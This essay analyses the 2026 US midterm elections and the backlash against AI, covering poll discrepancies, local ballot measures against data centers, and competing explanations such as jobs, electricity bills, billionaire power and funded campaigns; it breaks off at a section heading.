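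The AI super PAC Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. A win in such a seat isn't evidence of how voters see the AI industry. The spending may still be worthwhile, because a member of Congress may remember who helped.

Statistics about losses can mislead as well. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races decided, at a cost of $74.7 million. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money spent on a single race, which Husted lost in Ohio. The count also treats Public First, a pro-regulation group, as part of the industry, so its candidate's defeat in Alabama was counted as a loss for AI money.

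A fairer test would compare swing districts where Democrats ran ads about AI with similar districts where they didn't. Curi reports that Democrats ousted Republicans in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania after ads attacked them for voting in 2025 to override state AI laws. Suppose the Democratic vote rose by 9 points in those districts and by 8 points in similar ones without the ads. The ads would account for about 1 point, enough to matter in a close race but a small part of the overall gain. Even that comparison could mislead if Democrats ran the ads where voters were already angry about data centers.

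### 56% or 1%

Two voter surveys seem to contradict each other about how much AI mattered. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Mills describes a webinar in which Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican firm Cygnal, said that in its poll AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote".

Both figures can be right, because a voter can have many major factors but only one that comes first. Suppose two polls list the same 12 issues, and the average voter considers six of them major factors. In the first poll, people rate every issue, so the percentages add up to 600% and the average issue gets 50%. In the second they choose one, so the percentages add up to 100% and the average issue gets about 8%. More generally, if there are m issues and the average voter calls k of them major, then

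average share when rating = k/m

average share when choosing = 1/m

The change of question alone therefore divides the average figure by k, even if nobody has changed their mind about anything.

That explains much of the gap, but not all. With k at six, AI's 56% would fall to about 9% if people picked at random among the issues they considered major. For it to fall to 1%, nearly everyone who called AI a major factor must have put something else first. So the NBC figure shows that AI was on many voters' minds, at least once the pollster had mentioned it, but it was hardly anyone's main reason in the Cygnal poll.

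The two polls also seem to have given voters different options. NBC combined AI with data centers, while Buchanan mentioned only AI. A voter who blamed a data center for a higher electricity bill might call data centers a major factor in NBC's poll but choose the cost of living in Cygnal's.

The Blue Rose and Who Decides polls from earlier in the year also fit the low ranking. NBC's exit polls found that voters were most concerned with the economy (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*). The headline of EPIC's *Tech Insider*, "56% Cite AI in Vote", makes it sound as if voters had brought up AI themselves.

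Neither poll can show whether AI changed the result. A lifelong Democrat could sincerely call AI crucial and still have voted the same way if ChatGPT had never existed. Still, 1% can matter in a very close race. If AI makes 1% of voters switch from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin moves by 2 points. But some of Cygnal's 1% were surely going to vote Democratic anyway, and a few may have voted for a candidate who supports the industry.

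Hashim, writing in Transformer, is probably closest to the evidence in judging that AI played some role but doesn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Huddleston and Gardner, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, lists AI's role in the election separately from its role in voters' decisions. The distinction is useful because AI was plainly important in the campaign, bringing in more than $70 million and giving Democrats a new line of attack, whether or not many people voted on it.

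People can rank AI low as a reason to vote and still be unhappy with AI companies. When Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told the same webinar that voters felt the world was changing faster and that they had less and less control over it. He said they weren't angry about any one thing AI had done.

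## Local votes and protests against data centers

On November 3, 2026, American voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. These votes are the clearest case so far of a backlash with legal force. They are weaker evidence of public opinion of the tech elite, because opponents talked mostly about electricity, water and land, and in at least one town nobody knew which company would use the building.

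### What was on the ballot

The local votes on data centers took place in ten states, and 21 of the votes were in Ohio. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists what the measures did. It was written for Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections.

| What voters did | Measures | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 |
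| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a voter approval requirement or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio 4, Wisconsin 1 |
| Rejected a rezoning, a land use or an agreement that would have helped a project | 6 | Ohio 5, Nevada 1 |
| Took the side against data centers in an advisory vote | 9 | Illinois 7, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 |
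| Rejected an extra review of some developments, including data centers | 1 | North Dakota 1 |

The developers' side won only once, in Harwood, a town of 940 people (last row). The total of 41 somewhat overstates the number of separate fights, because four of the Ohio measures were about parcels of land in one city, Wilmington. Counting those four as one and leaving out the nine advisory votes gives 29 legally binding decisions.

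Most voters evidently knew what they were voting on in these measures. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that a yes vote limited data centers in 28 of the measures and helped them in 13. Voters approved 27 of the 28 and rejected all 13, so voters choosing no because they were unsure can't explain the results.

The 41 places are not typical of the country, though. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled or decided had come from citizen petitions. A petition needs organized opponents, and residents who are happy with their town's data center have no reason to start one.

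Low turnout is a less likely explanation because these votes were on the midterm ballot, so people who came to choose a governor or a senator also voted on data centers. The margins were also large where local reports give them. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87% of voters approved a rule requiring developers who want tax breaks to offer the village financial guarantees.

The first such referendum was in April in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the company Vantage planned a $15 billion campus for OpenAI and Oracle, according to Ballotpedia News. Voters approved limits on future data centers by about two to one (Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Business groups had sued the city for holding the vote, and a judge let it go ahead but warned that a court could throw out the result (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*, 2026).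 Five more places voted before November, and all of them also approved limits.

### Upper Sandusky

Upper Sandusky, a city of fewer than 7,000 people in northwest Ohio, banned data centers with nearly 77% of the vote. According to the VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026), Smartland Energy had proposed a 150-megawatt gas power plant in June. The plant would occupy 46 acres and sell its electricity to a data center on the 100 acres next door. Smartland said it "would not build, own or run" the data center and that nobody had yet picked the company that would.

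Angela Huffman, a farmer who lives about 10 miles away, read about the plan in a newspaper, which put the cost of the data center at nearly $1 billion. She and other organizers began collecting signatures to add a ban to the city's charter. Huffman said people already knew and worried about data centers, so the hard part was reaching enough people in time. A soybean processing plant under construction was already straining local infrastructure, and she thought a data center would make that worse.

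Two days after the vote, Smartland wrote on Facebook that it respected the result and would take some time to reflect on it.

Because nobody knew who would run the data center, the voters can't have been punishing a particular technology company. Voters elsewhere in Ohio knew whose project it was. Piqua banned data centers by two to one after its commissioners approved one for Meta. Trenton's ban, which organizers hoped would keep out an 18-building Amazon campus, passed with 80% of the vote (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*). The vote against the data center with no known operator was larger than Piqua's and about as large as Trenton's. Three towns are too few to measure the effect of a famous name, but the first vote shows that opponents can win without one.

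Some Upper Sandusky voters may still have had Big Tech as a whole in mind, as Huffman did. She said the system was "tilted in favor of big tech" because developers get tax breaks and communities lack local protections. But she also said that she isn't against AI, and that there would have been less opposition on a more level playing field. She may be more inclined than her neighbors to think about corporate power, since she runs Farm Action, a group that monitors corporate consolidation in farming.

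### Polls on data centers

In national polls, more people oppose a new data center nearby than support one, but the share opposed ranges from under half to about 70%.

| Poll | Date | Opposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 49% |
| Gallup, in Rogelberg | Published May 2026 | About 70% |
| Fox News | June 2026 | 67% |
| Annenberg, in Common Dreams | Reported August 2026 | More than 60% |
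| CBS News exit poll | November 2026 | "Big majorities" |

Most of the gap between the lowest and highest figures probably comes from the answer options. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Among people who took a side, the share opposed was

49 / (49 + 21) = 70%

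which matches Gallup's figure and is close to Fox's. Fox's published result doesn't include a neutral answer. Nobody knows which way Annenberg's neutral group would have gone if pressed. If all of them had chosen support, opponents would have lost by a point or two.

Common Dreams wrote in August that a recent Annenberg poll found opposition above 60%, probably referring to the survey from June and July. Chance alone would rarely produce a rise of 11 points or more between two surveys of about 1,300 people. But Common Dreams doesn't give the question's wording, and if Annenberg dropped the neutral answer the second time, opinion may not have changed.

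Opinion seems to have worsened since 2025. Fortune (2025) mentions a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans would have welcomed a data center nearby. About half a year later, Annenberg found 21% in support, or 30% of those who took a side. The difference in wording is unlikely to explain the drop, since "welcome" is, if anything, warmer than "support".

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters also opposed a data center in their community but still voted mainly for Republicans. In an October NBC News poll, only 3% called data centers the most important issue facing the country, according to Christian Britschgi in Reason, a libertarian magazine.

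### The reasons opponents give

Electricity bills seem to be the biggest worry. Britschgi calls higher electricity prices voters' primary concern about data centers, and only 14% of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to have a good effect on household utility costs. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, also lists water and land use, pressure on the power grid, and noise from generators and cooling systems.

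The measures mostly deal with electricity, water and land. Many of the bans apply only to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, roughly the average use of 20,000 American homes. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development, whether or not it is a data center, that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Two Ohio townships voted on zoning as a way to preserve farmland. None of the measures Bonatesta describes limits who may own a data center or how many one company may have. But a town may have no legal way to ban Amazon and admit a smaller company, so even voters who cared about ownership would probably have ended up with similar measures.

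Tax breaks come up both in Huffman's complaint and in Perry's new rule. Evidence of anger about secret negotiations is more indirect. The day after the election, members of the industry group Infrastructure for America publicly pledged to operate transparently, presumably because people had complained. In Visakhapatnam, India, where Google plans a large data center, protesters have complained directly about a lack of transparency, as well as about land and water.

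Resentment of the companies and their owners is easiest to find among campaigners. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the 25-megawatt proposal, told elected officials after the vote to "stop the self-dealing, corporate fealty, and greed". At one city council meeting on a $5.1 billion data center, protesters brought a guillotine, and the company's representatives left. But campaigners and protesters care far more about the issue than the average voter. There were 142 protests against data centers in 42 states in July 2026, and even if 200 people had attended each one, the total would be under 30,000 nationwide.

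### The building or its owners

There is a good case that these protests are ordinary opposition to a large building project. Data centers are noisy, use a lot of power and take up farmland, and people fought them before the AI boom. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, residents of Catlett, Virginia, organized against one because of its noise, its use of water and power, and the loss of historic buildings. Elsewhere in Virginia, a group opposed a dam and the lights outside fast-food restaurants before it fought Amazon's plans. If residents would have resisted a chicken-processing plant just as strongly, the votes are weak evidence of what they think about AI.

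The opposing argument is that data centers are the one part of AI that residents can vote on. The public can't vote on what OpenAI releases or on how many votes Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry, but a town can decide what companies build on its land. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that blocking the buildings gives Americans a tangible way to fight back (Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*). She also mentions bills and health worries, so she isn't claiming that anger at the companies is the only motive.

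In October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites. Many of them presumably live nowhere near a proposed site, which suggests that people don't oppose data centers only because they don't want one near their own home. They may still have a practical reason, because a data center can raise electricity prices for customers far away.

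Agsten and Bruine de Bruin's October poll showed that distrust of big tech companies over data centers is common. But people who distrust Amazon can vote against a data center because of the noise rather than the distrust. Distrust may also add to these practical worries, if people don't believe the company's promises about noise or bills.

An experiment could separate opposition to AI or Meta from ordinary objections, such as noise and water use. Researchers could describe the same building to everyone, with the same noise, jobs, taxes and use of power and water, but tell random groups that it was a data center for Meta's AI, a data center for hospital records, or a factory. If 65% opposed Meta's data center, 62% the hospital data center and 60% the factory, ordinary objections would explain nearly all of the opposition. If 65% opposed Meta's data center but only 40% opposed the other two,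 AI or Meta would matter a great deal. Telling a fourth group that the building was an AI data center owned by the town could show which.

Voting records could also help show why people oppose data centers. If noise and land are the main reasons, opposition should be strongest in the precincts closest to the site, whereas distance should matter less if people are voting against the AI industry. Researchers could also compare these results with local votes on warehouses, quarries and wind farms. Winning 40 of 41 would be less remarkable if opponents of other big projects also win most of the votes they manage to force, as they may.

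Opponents' reactions to a better offer from a company would also help show why they object. Someone who objects to higher bills might accept a data center that pays for its own power, while someone who objects to the tech elite would not. The November ballots mostly didn't give voters the option of a better offer. Twenty of the 27 restrictions they approved were bans or moratoriums, and a resident who wanted a better deal could only vote for the ban or let the project go ahead on the existing terms.

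### The projects since the vote

The votes have stopped or endangered several projects, but a month is too short to tell how much less the companies will build. Trenton's ban prevents the city from annexing 600 acres for Amazon's campus and casts doubt on a site that developer Prologis is already building (Nissley (2026), in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*). Rogelberg reports that a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby will probably go ahead. In Sunbury, Ohio, the fate of another possible Amazon project is unclear.

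Some headlines overstate what a vote achieved. Rogelberg writes that Ashville, Ohio, voted to block a data center campus entirely, though construction had already begun. According to Bonatesta, voters rejected a summary of terms meant to guide the village's negotiations with the company EdgeConneX. That makes the project harder but may not stop it.

Companies can also look for a site in a neighboring town. On November 10, a week after Trenton's vote, two zoning boards moved to stop a large data center campus in neighboring St. Clair Township (Shakur (2026), in *Saint Clair Township moves to block data centers*). In Columbus, a much bigger city, campaigners can now collect the just over 12,000 signatures they need for a 2027 vote on banning large data centers (Shillcock (2026), in *Columbus could see ballot issue banning large data centers in 2027*).

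Statewide campaigns are harder to win. Conserve Ohio failed to get the 413,487 signatures its constitutional amendment needed by July and is now aiming for the November 2027 ballot. The group is also asking Ohio's lawmakers to pass a 12-month moratorium before the end of the year.

Officials had imposed many moratoriums without a public vote. Ohio already had about 125 local moratoriums before the election. New York's governor paused some environmental permits for the largest data centers in July, and the governor of Texas paused new approvals in August until an audit of grid connections was finished. The newly elected governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised moratoriums, according to Mansoor. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes all three states as data center hot spots, so statewide moratoriums there would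 affect far more construction than the local votes have.

For now, the data center buildup is much larger than anything voters have stopped. Ohio has more than 200 working data centers, and companies plan to invest up to $40 billion in AI infrastructure there by 2030. A ban in Upper Sandusky blocks at most one project of about $1 billion, and the company that would have used it can look for another site.

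### Revenue and jobs

Supporters say data centers bring economic growth, jobs and a larger tax base, according to *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government (Scott, 2026). The tax argument is the strongest of these for a small town. If a town of 7,000 people could tax a $1 billion data center at 1% a year, it would collect $10 million a year, or more than $1,400 per resident. Officials in Powhatan County, Virginia, approved a $3 billion data center in 2025 largely because the revenue would make the county less dependent on taxing people's homes.

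That argument fails if the town grants a full tax exemption, because it would collect nothing and still have the noise and the extra demand for power. Perry's voters addressed this without a ban, and a developer can still get a tax break there if it guarantees the revenue it promised.

Jobs are a weaker argument for data centers because most are in construction and end when the building is finished. Common Dreams notes that opponents often point out how few long-term jobs remain. The jobs may seem worth the trouble to a town that has just lost a factory but not to one that already has plenty of work.

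In a recall election, Piqua's voters removed the mayor, the vice-mayor and a third commissioner from office because they had approved Meta's data center (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). Other local officials now have a personal reason to refuse data centers, even if they think the revenue would be good for their town.

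## Competing explanations of the backlash

Worries about jobs and other concrete harms seem to explain more of Americans' hostility to AI than resentment of billionaires does. But people with one complaint about AI usually have several, so the evidence rarely rules an explanation out. Most commentators try to explain why people dislike AI, which is easier than explaining why some of those people go on to vote or protest against it.

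### Rule by a few billionaires

In *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, which published the piece, suggests that AI has come to stand for a society in which "tech lords" make the big decisions for their own benefit. He attributes this to the very small number of people who make the main decisions about AI, who say it will disrupt everyone's lives and who are so rich that they live in a different world from everyone else.

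Marshall poses this partly as a question, and warns that what makes logical sense may have little to do with what the public feels. In another article for Talking Points Memo, he distinguishes the technology from the political alliances forming around it, which means someone could like chatbots and still object to the people who own them.

In The New Daily's *Voters of all political persuasions loath 'Big Tech' billionaires* (2026), former US labor secretary Robert Reich argues that technology billionaires give politicians money in return for favorable policies, as the "robber barons" of the late nineteenth century did, and that under Donald Trump everyone can see it. For example, Apple's Tim Cook gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom, and Apple got exemptions from tariffs. Reich concludes that Americans hate these billionaires and may demand reforms like the antitrust laws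 and progressive taxes of the early twentieth century. His examples don't prove that the gifts bought the favors or show how many voters know about either.

If resentment of the tech elite drives the backlash, we would expect people who distrust technology companies to want more regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link. The explanation could still be right, because people who resent elites may also distrust the government, and so may not want it to write the rules.

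If worry about concentrated power explains the backlash, it should also rank high among people's stated fears. The five most common fears in Anthropic's survey were job loss, becoming unable to think without AI, misinformation, criminal use and surveillance. It's unclear from Anthropic's text whether concentrated power was on its list of 20 harms. If it was, it came well behind job loss, which worried 64% of people. Only three of the harms worried a majority, and the least common fear was shared by 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Concentrated power would therefore have worried between 27% and 50%.

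*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a more direct test by the website Clearer Thinking. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible problems with AI. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Concentration of power ranked fifth, giving up control to AI seventh, inequality eleventh and superintelligence thirteenth.

Concentrated power ranked fairly high, at fifth of 16 concerns, but the order is only approximate. The sample was small and came from an online recruitment platform, and only the top three concerns stood clearly above the bottom twelve. Concentrated power might also deserve a higher rank, since the description of authoritarian control included surveillance by "powerful entities" as well as governments. Inequality's low rank counts more strongly against Marshall, who wonders whether opposition to AI has become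 inseparable from the debate about wealth. FrameWorks' finding that people blame individual "bad actors" for AI's harms also counts against this idea.

Reich's version does not easily explain the backlash among Republicans. In a Gallup poll that Fortune (2026) cites, 75% of Democrats opposed data center construction, but so did about 63% of Republicans. If Trump's favors to billionaires were the main cause, the gap should be much larger. Some conservatives do have a similar complaint, though. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser who represents Big Tech.

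The writer Jasmine Sun calls this kind of hostility "AI populism", a view of AI as "an elite political project to be resisted" (Sun (2026), *AI populism's warning shots*). The journalist Brian Merchant disputes that this is a new worldview. He argues that people see AI as an extension of a system that was already unfair (quoted in the blog post *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*). If he is right, we would expect people to feel much the same about other powerful industries. Cygnal's respondents did, naming health insurers and drug companies alongside AI companies as targets for a crackdown.

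### Jobs, bills and children

A simpler explanation is that people expect AI to leave them worse off. Sun quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, who argues that people judge a new technology by how it affects their incomes. The telescope let astronomers do something new and put few people out of work, while the power loom replaced hand-loom weavers, who resisted it. Frey's argument implies that workers will also resist AI if it replaces them as the loom did.

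The fears people report fit this explanation well. Job loss was the most common fear in every state Anthropic surveyed, from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa. Child safety and privacy were the only areas where most people wanted the government to play more than a minimal role. Electricity bills seem to be the main worry about data centers.

People with more to lose do worry more, to some extent. Worry about job loss was nearly 10 points higher among Americans with postgraduate degrees than among those with at most a high school education, and Anthropic points out that AI is already taking on more of the kind of work the graduates do. In Michigan, young union members told the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo that they feared borrowing money and spending years to learn a skill, only for AI to take the jobs (Mills).

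But the Clearer Thinking study suggests that people aren't mainly worried about how AI affects them personally. In the study, 55% reported high concern about AI's effects on society, compared with 35% for its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% were more concerned about themselves.

They may be thinking of their children's jobs or of costs that haven't reached them yet. Most of the rise in concern that Pew recorded came in the first months after ChatGPT's release, before many people could have lost a job to it. The explanation is most plausible if "costs" includes those that people expect others to bear. But that makes it harder to distinguish from Marshall's explanation, since anyone who thinks AI will take other people's jobs is likely to ask who gets the money.

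### Losing control

Mamo instead thinks voters were angry because they felt they were losing control of a fast-changing world, not because of anything specific AI had done.

*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a pollster's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, extends the idea to work and business. Young people in focus groups thought AI was shifting power from workers to employers. In a survey of business leaders, 86% agreed that owning and controlling the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. The essay concludes that all the data reflect worry about who is in control.

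One of the essay's own results is evidence against this explanation. When asked whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or falling out of human control, voters leaned toward the economy. The essay argues that for workers and business leaders, economic change and the question of who is in charge "go hand in hand". That may be true, but by that reasoning almost any worry counts as a worry about control. A worker who fears a layoff and a company that doesn't want competitors to benefit from its data have different problems, and a policy that solved one might do nothing for the other.

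If a growing sense of lost control were behind the hostility, polls should show that sense growing. The Fox News poll from June found no such change in nearly 30 years, but people may have been thinking of their phones, not of their careers or their town. The pollster Brent Buchanan heard something closer to Mamo's account in focus groups about data centers. When participants learned that the buildings help run Netflix and GPS, some replied that those services already worked fine, so why build more? (Mills)

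Loss of control is probably the best explanation of why people go from disliking AI to acting against it. Sun's friends in the industry complain that blocking data centers only moves them elsewhere, and Sun thinks they are probably right but are missing the point. Most people know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what these companies build, so they use the few kinds of power they have, such as a zoning vote.

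### Old distrust and new warnings

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, traces the hostility to distrust of large technology companies, especially social media platforms. In his account, AI executives then added to the hostility by warning the public about job losses and other dangers, and people believed them.

Donald Kendal, writing for the conservative site The Blaze, explains that the distrust could exist in both parties because the left had long been wary of powerful corporations and the right became wary after years of fights over social media censorship. He also cites warnings from Elon Musk, who has mentioned a 20% chance of annihilation, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who has mentioned a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Fortune (2026) adds that fear can be good marketing, since a product that could end the world sounds powerful.

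The polls support part of this, since distrust of Google, Apple and Amazon was rising before ChatGPT existed. But Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly changed between 2021 and December 2022, so the older distrust can't have been enough by itself to cause the backlash. Kendal's point about censorship fits the past better than the present. If anger over censorship were still the main cause, Republicans should be the more hostile party, but they are now less likely than Democrats to distrust AI companies or to say AI is moving too fast.

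Pew may already have the data for a better test. It has used the same panel for years, so it could check whether the members most critical of social media companies in 2020 became the most hostile to AI by 2026. A strong link between the two attitudes among people with the same politics, age and education would support Persily's explanation.

The executives' warnings about extinction don't seem to have influenced the public much. AI "going rogue" came last of the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey, and superintelligence was near the bottom in Clearer Thinking's. The executives' warnings about jobs may have influenced people more, since job loss ranks so high, though people could have worried about their jobs without Amodei's warnings.

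The Clearer Thinking study also tested whether describing the dangers in more detail makes people more concerned. A random half of the participants read one sentence about each problem, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 in the second group. Travis M. treats this as evidence that more detail makes no meaningful difference.

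The study was too small to be that sure. Three quarters of participants had average scores above 2, and the median was 2.63. If scores were roughly bell-shaped, that implies a standard deviation of about 0.93. The margin of error on the difference between groups of 200 and 203 is then

margin = 1.96 × 0.93 × √( 1/200 + 1/203 ) ≈ 0.18

so the longer descriptions could have raised concern by as much as 0.32, or not at all. Reading a few paragraphs in a survey is also much less than hearing warnings from famous executives for three years.

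Warnings about AI may strongly affect a few people even if most voters ignore them. In April 2026, a 20-year-old man threw a Molotov cocktail into Sam Altman's home. According to Sun, the man had written about the risk of extinction and called AI executives psychopaths, but Sun doesn't claim to know his motive.

### A funded campaign

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, has argued that the hostility isn't genuine. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes his argument. Donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to try to do as much good as possible, have put more than $1 billion into work on catastrophic risks from AI. Hundreds of groups now promote similar warnings. In one poll, 83% of people in China but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Sacks concludes that "propaganda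 money" turned Americans against AI.

The billion dollars paid for studying the risks as well as warning about them, and some of the donors' money went to technical research at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Sacks also has a stake in the argument because he recently launched his own AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

If the campaign had worked, the public should share the donors' fears. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, and the low rank of rogue AI among public concerns supports him. But the 27% of Americans who worry about rogue AI are still a lot of people, and the campaign may have persuaded some of them.

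The comparison with China is weak evidence too. Confidence in big technology companies is also low in New Zealand, Denmark and France, and American donors seem unlikely to be responsible for all of that. Another reason for the gap, according to the blog post that quotes Merchant, is that living standards in China have risen enormously since 1979, so people there expect to share in the gains from AI. Chinese respondents may also be reluctant to criticize a technology their government promotes.

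Strom (2026) makes a more careful case in *What's Behind the Current Anti-AI Propaganda Campaign?* Strom accepts that it may be reasonable to worry that AI could destroy humanity, but asks who arranged the attention that one such warning received. The warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon's posts got millions of views in a day, although Coxon had almost no followers and said nothing new. The Wall Street Journal had the story before the posts went up.

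Someone may well have arranged it, but it doesn't seem to have moved opinion much. Two weeks later, the share of adults who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast was almost the same as Pew had found in February. The two pollsters' methods differ a little, so this comparison could miss a small effect.

Others blame foreign governments. After hundreds of people protested against a huge data center in Utah, its lead investor, Kevin O'Leary, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organizers were proxies for China. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit.

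The best evidence of foreign involvement comes from Alethea, a company that tracks influence campaigns. It found accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran spreading criticism of American data centers, but much of the material was accurate reporting by American news organizations. Alethea said its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". According to the WIRED article *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, OpenAI found a campaign that used ChatGPT to make images attacking data centers, but saw no sign that the images had spread widely.

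A widely repeated claim that foreign donors gave $39 million to the movement against data centers is misleading. As Masley explains in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, the donors were Europeans who gave to climate and other progressive groups, mostly over ten years or more, and some of those groups later opposed data centers. In two Heatmap polls that Masley cites, voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby in August 2025, but by May 2026, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. Most of the $39 million was given too early to explain such a sudden shift.

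Money has also gone into swaying the public in favor of data centers. Build American AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for them, has said it has $50 million in cash (Ecarma, 2026, *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers*). Data centers are less popular than we would expect if money alone could create public opinion.

Politicians are a more plausible influence than secret donors, since millions of voters saw politicians' ads in 2026. Sun argues that politicians often use the issue of AI to promote policies they already wanted, such as Bernie Sanders's tax on billionaires. But national concern about AI had reached its present level by the summer of 2023, long before AI became a major campaign issue. Politicians probably did more to direct hostility at particular targets than to create it.

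### Whether the public is mistaken about who benefits

Some people in the industry think the public has misunderstood who gains from AI. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. A person who would pay $20 a month for a chatbot but uses the free version gains $20 a month that nobody records as income. If hundreds of millions of people gain like this, the benefits are spread widely, even though the profits go to a few. Ojha writes in *AI has a PR problem* that AI looks like abundance to people inside the industry but can look like extraction to people outside it.

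Sun replies that a large total benefit is little comfort to an illustrator or a cab driver who loses a job. If 100 people each gain $20 a month from a free chatbot, but one of them is an illustrator who loses $1,500 a month in work, the group is $500 a month better off. The illustrator is right to feel worse off, having lost $1,480 a month overall.

The economist Paul Krugman argues in *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026) that most Americans really do get little from the boom, and he calls AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs". About two-thirds of the cost of a large AI data center goes to computing hardware and related systems, most of it imported. Employment has fallen since late 2022 in the part of the economy that includes data centers, though that category also covers other businesses. His figures show that little of the spending reaches ordinary workers, but they don't count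 what people gain from using the products. They are therefore a better response to the claim about jobs than to the one about consumer surplus.

If the hostility came from misunderstanding AI, people who use it should be less hostile, but the evidence for this is mixed. People who use AI every day at work are less worried about job loss than people who never use it (54% against 70%), although early adopters may have been more optimistic to begin with. But the heaviest users want government involvement as much as everyone else. Young people use AI more than older people, yet a Gallup survey found that the share of Gen Z who felt angry about it rose from 22% to 31%, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It*.

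### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who were more concerned about one problem tended to be more concerned about all the others. The average correlation was 0.48, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. Someone who worries about jobs is therefore likely to worry about concentrated power too, and a poll can't easily show which worry came first. Some of the correlation may exist only because certain people choose high numbers on every scale.

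The causes may also depend on each other. For example, 40 in 100 voters might oppose a data center because they all expect higher bills and distrust the company's promise to pay the difference. If neither worry alone would make them object, either a guarantee on bills or trust in the company would end all of the opposition. Each worry would then explain 100% of the opposition, so it couldn't be divided into a share for each.

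It is more useful to ask what would make the hostility go away, because the explanations give different answers.

| Explanation | What should reduce hostility most |
| --- | --- |
| Rule by a few billionaires | Public or widely shared ownership of the same AI |
| Concrete costs | Full compensation for lost wages and higher bills |
| Loss of control | A right to refuse AI at work, or a vote on local projects |
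| Old distrust and warnings | A developer with a good reputation that people already trust |
| Funded campaigns | An end to the ads and grants |

A survey experiment could test the first three together. Researchers would describe the same AI system to 4,000 people and randomly vary whether a billionaire or the public owned it, whether displaced workers got full compensation, and whether employees could refuse to use it. About 500 people would read each of the eight versions. Researchers could still measure the effect of each feature by comparing 2,000 people with 2,000 others, with a margin of error of about 3 points. They could also test, less precisely, whether ownership matters only when workers get no compensation.

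Campaigns are harder to test in a survey because respondents can't forget ads they have already seen. Researchers could instead poll the same people before and after a group starts advertising in some randomly chosen cities but not others. Build American AI and its opponents both have the money to run such a test, and may already have done so privately to find out whether their ads work.

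## How politicians and AI companies have responded

As of early December 2026, none of the main federal proposals on who controls AI had become law. A few states have binding safety rules for companies that develop the most advanced models, and President Donald Trump has a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. Sponsors of the federal proposals mostly cite fairness or the dangers of AI and seldom mention polls, though many of their ideas are popular.

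### Half the votes for seven commissioners

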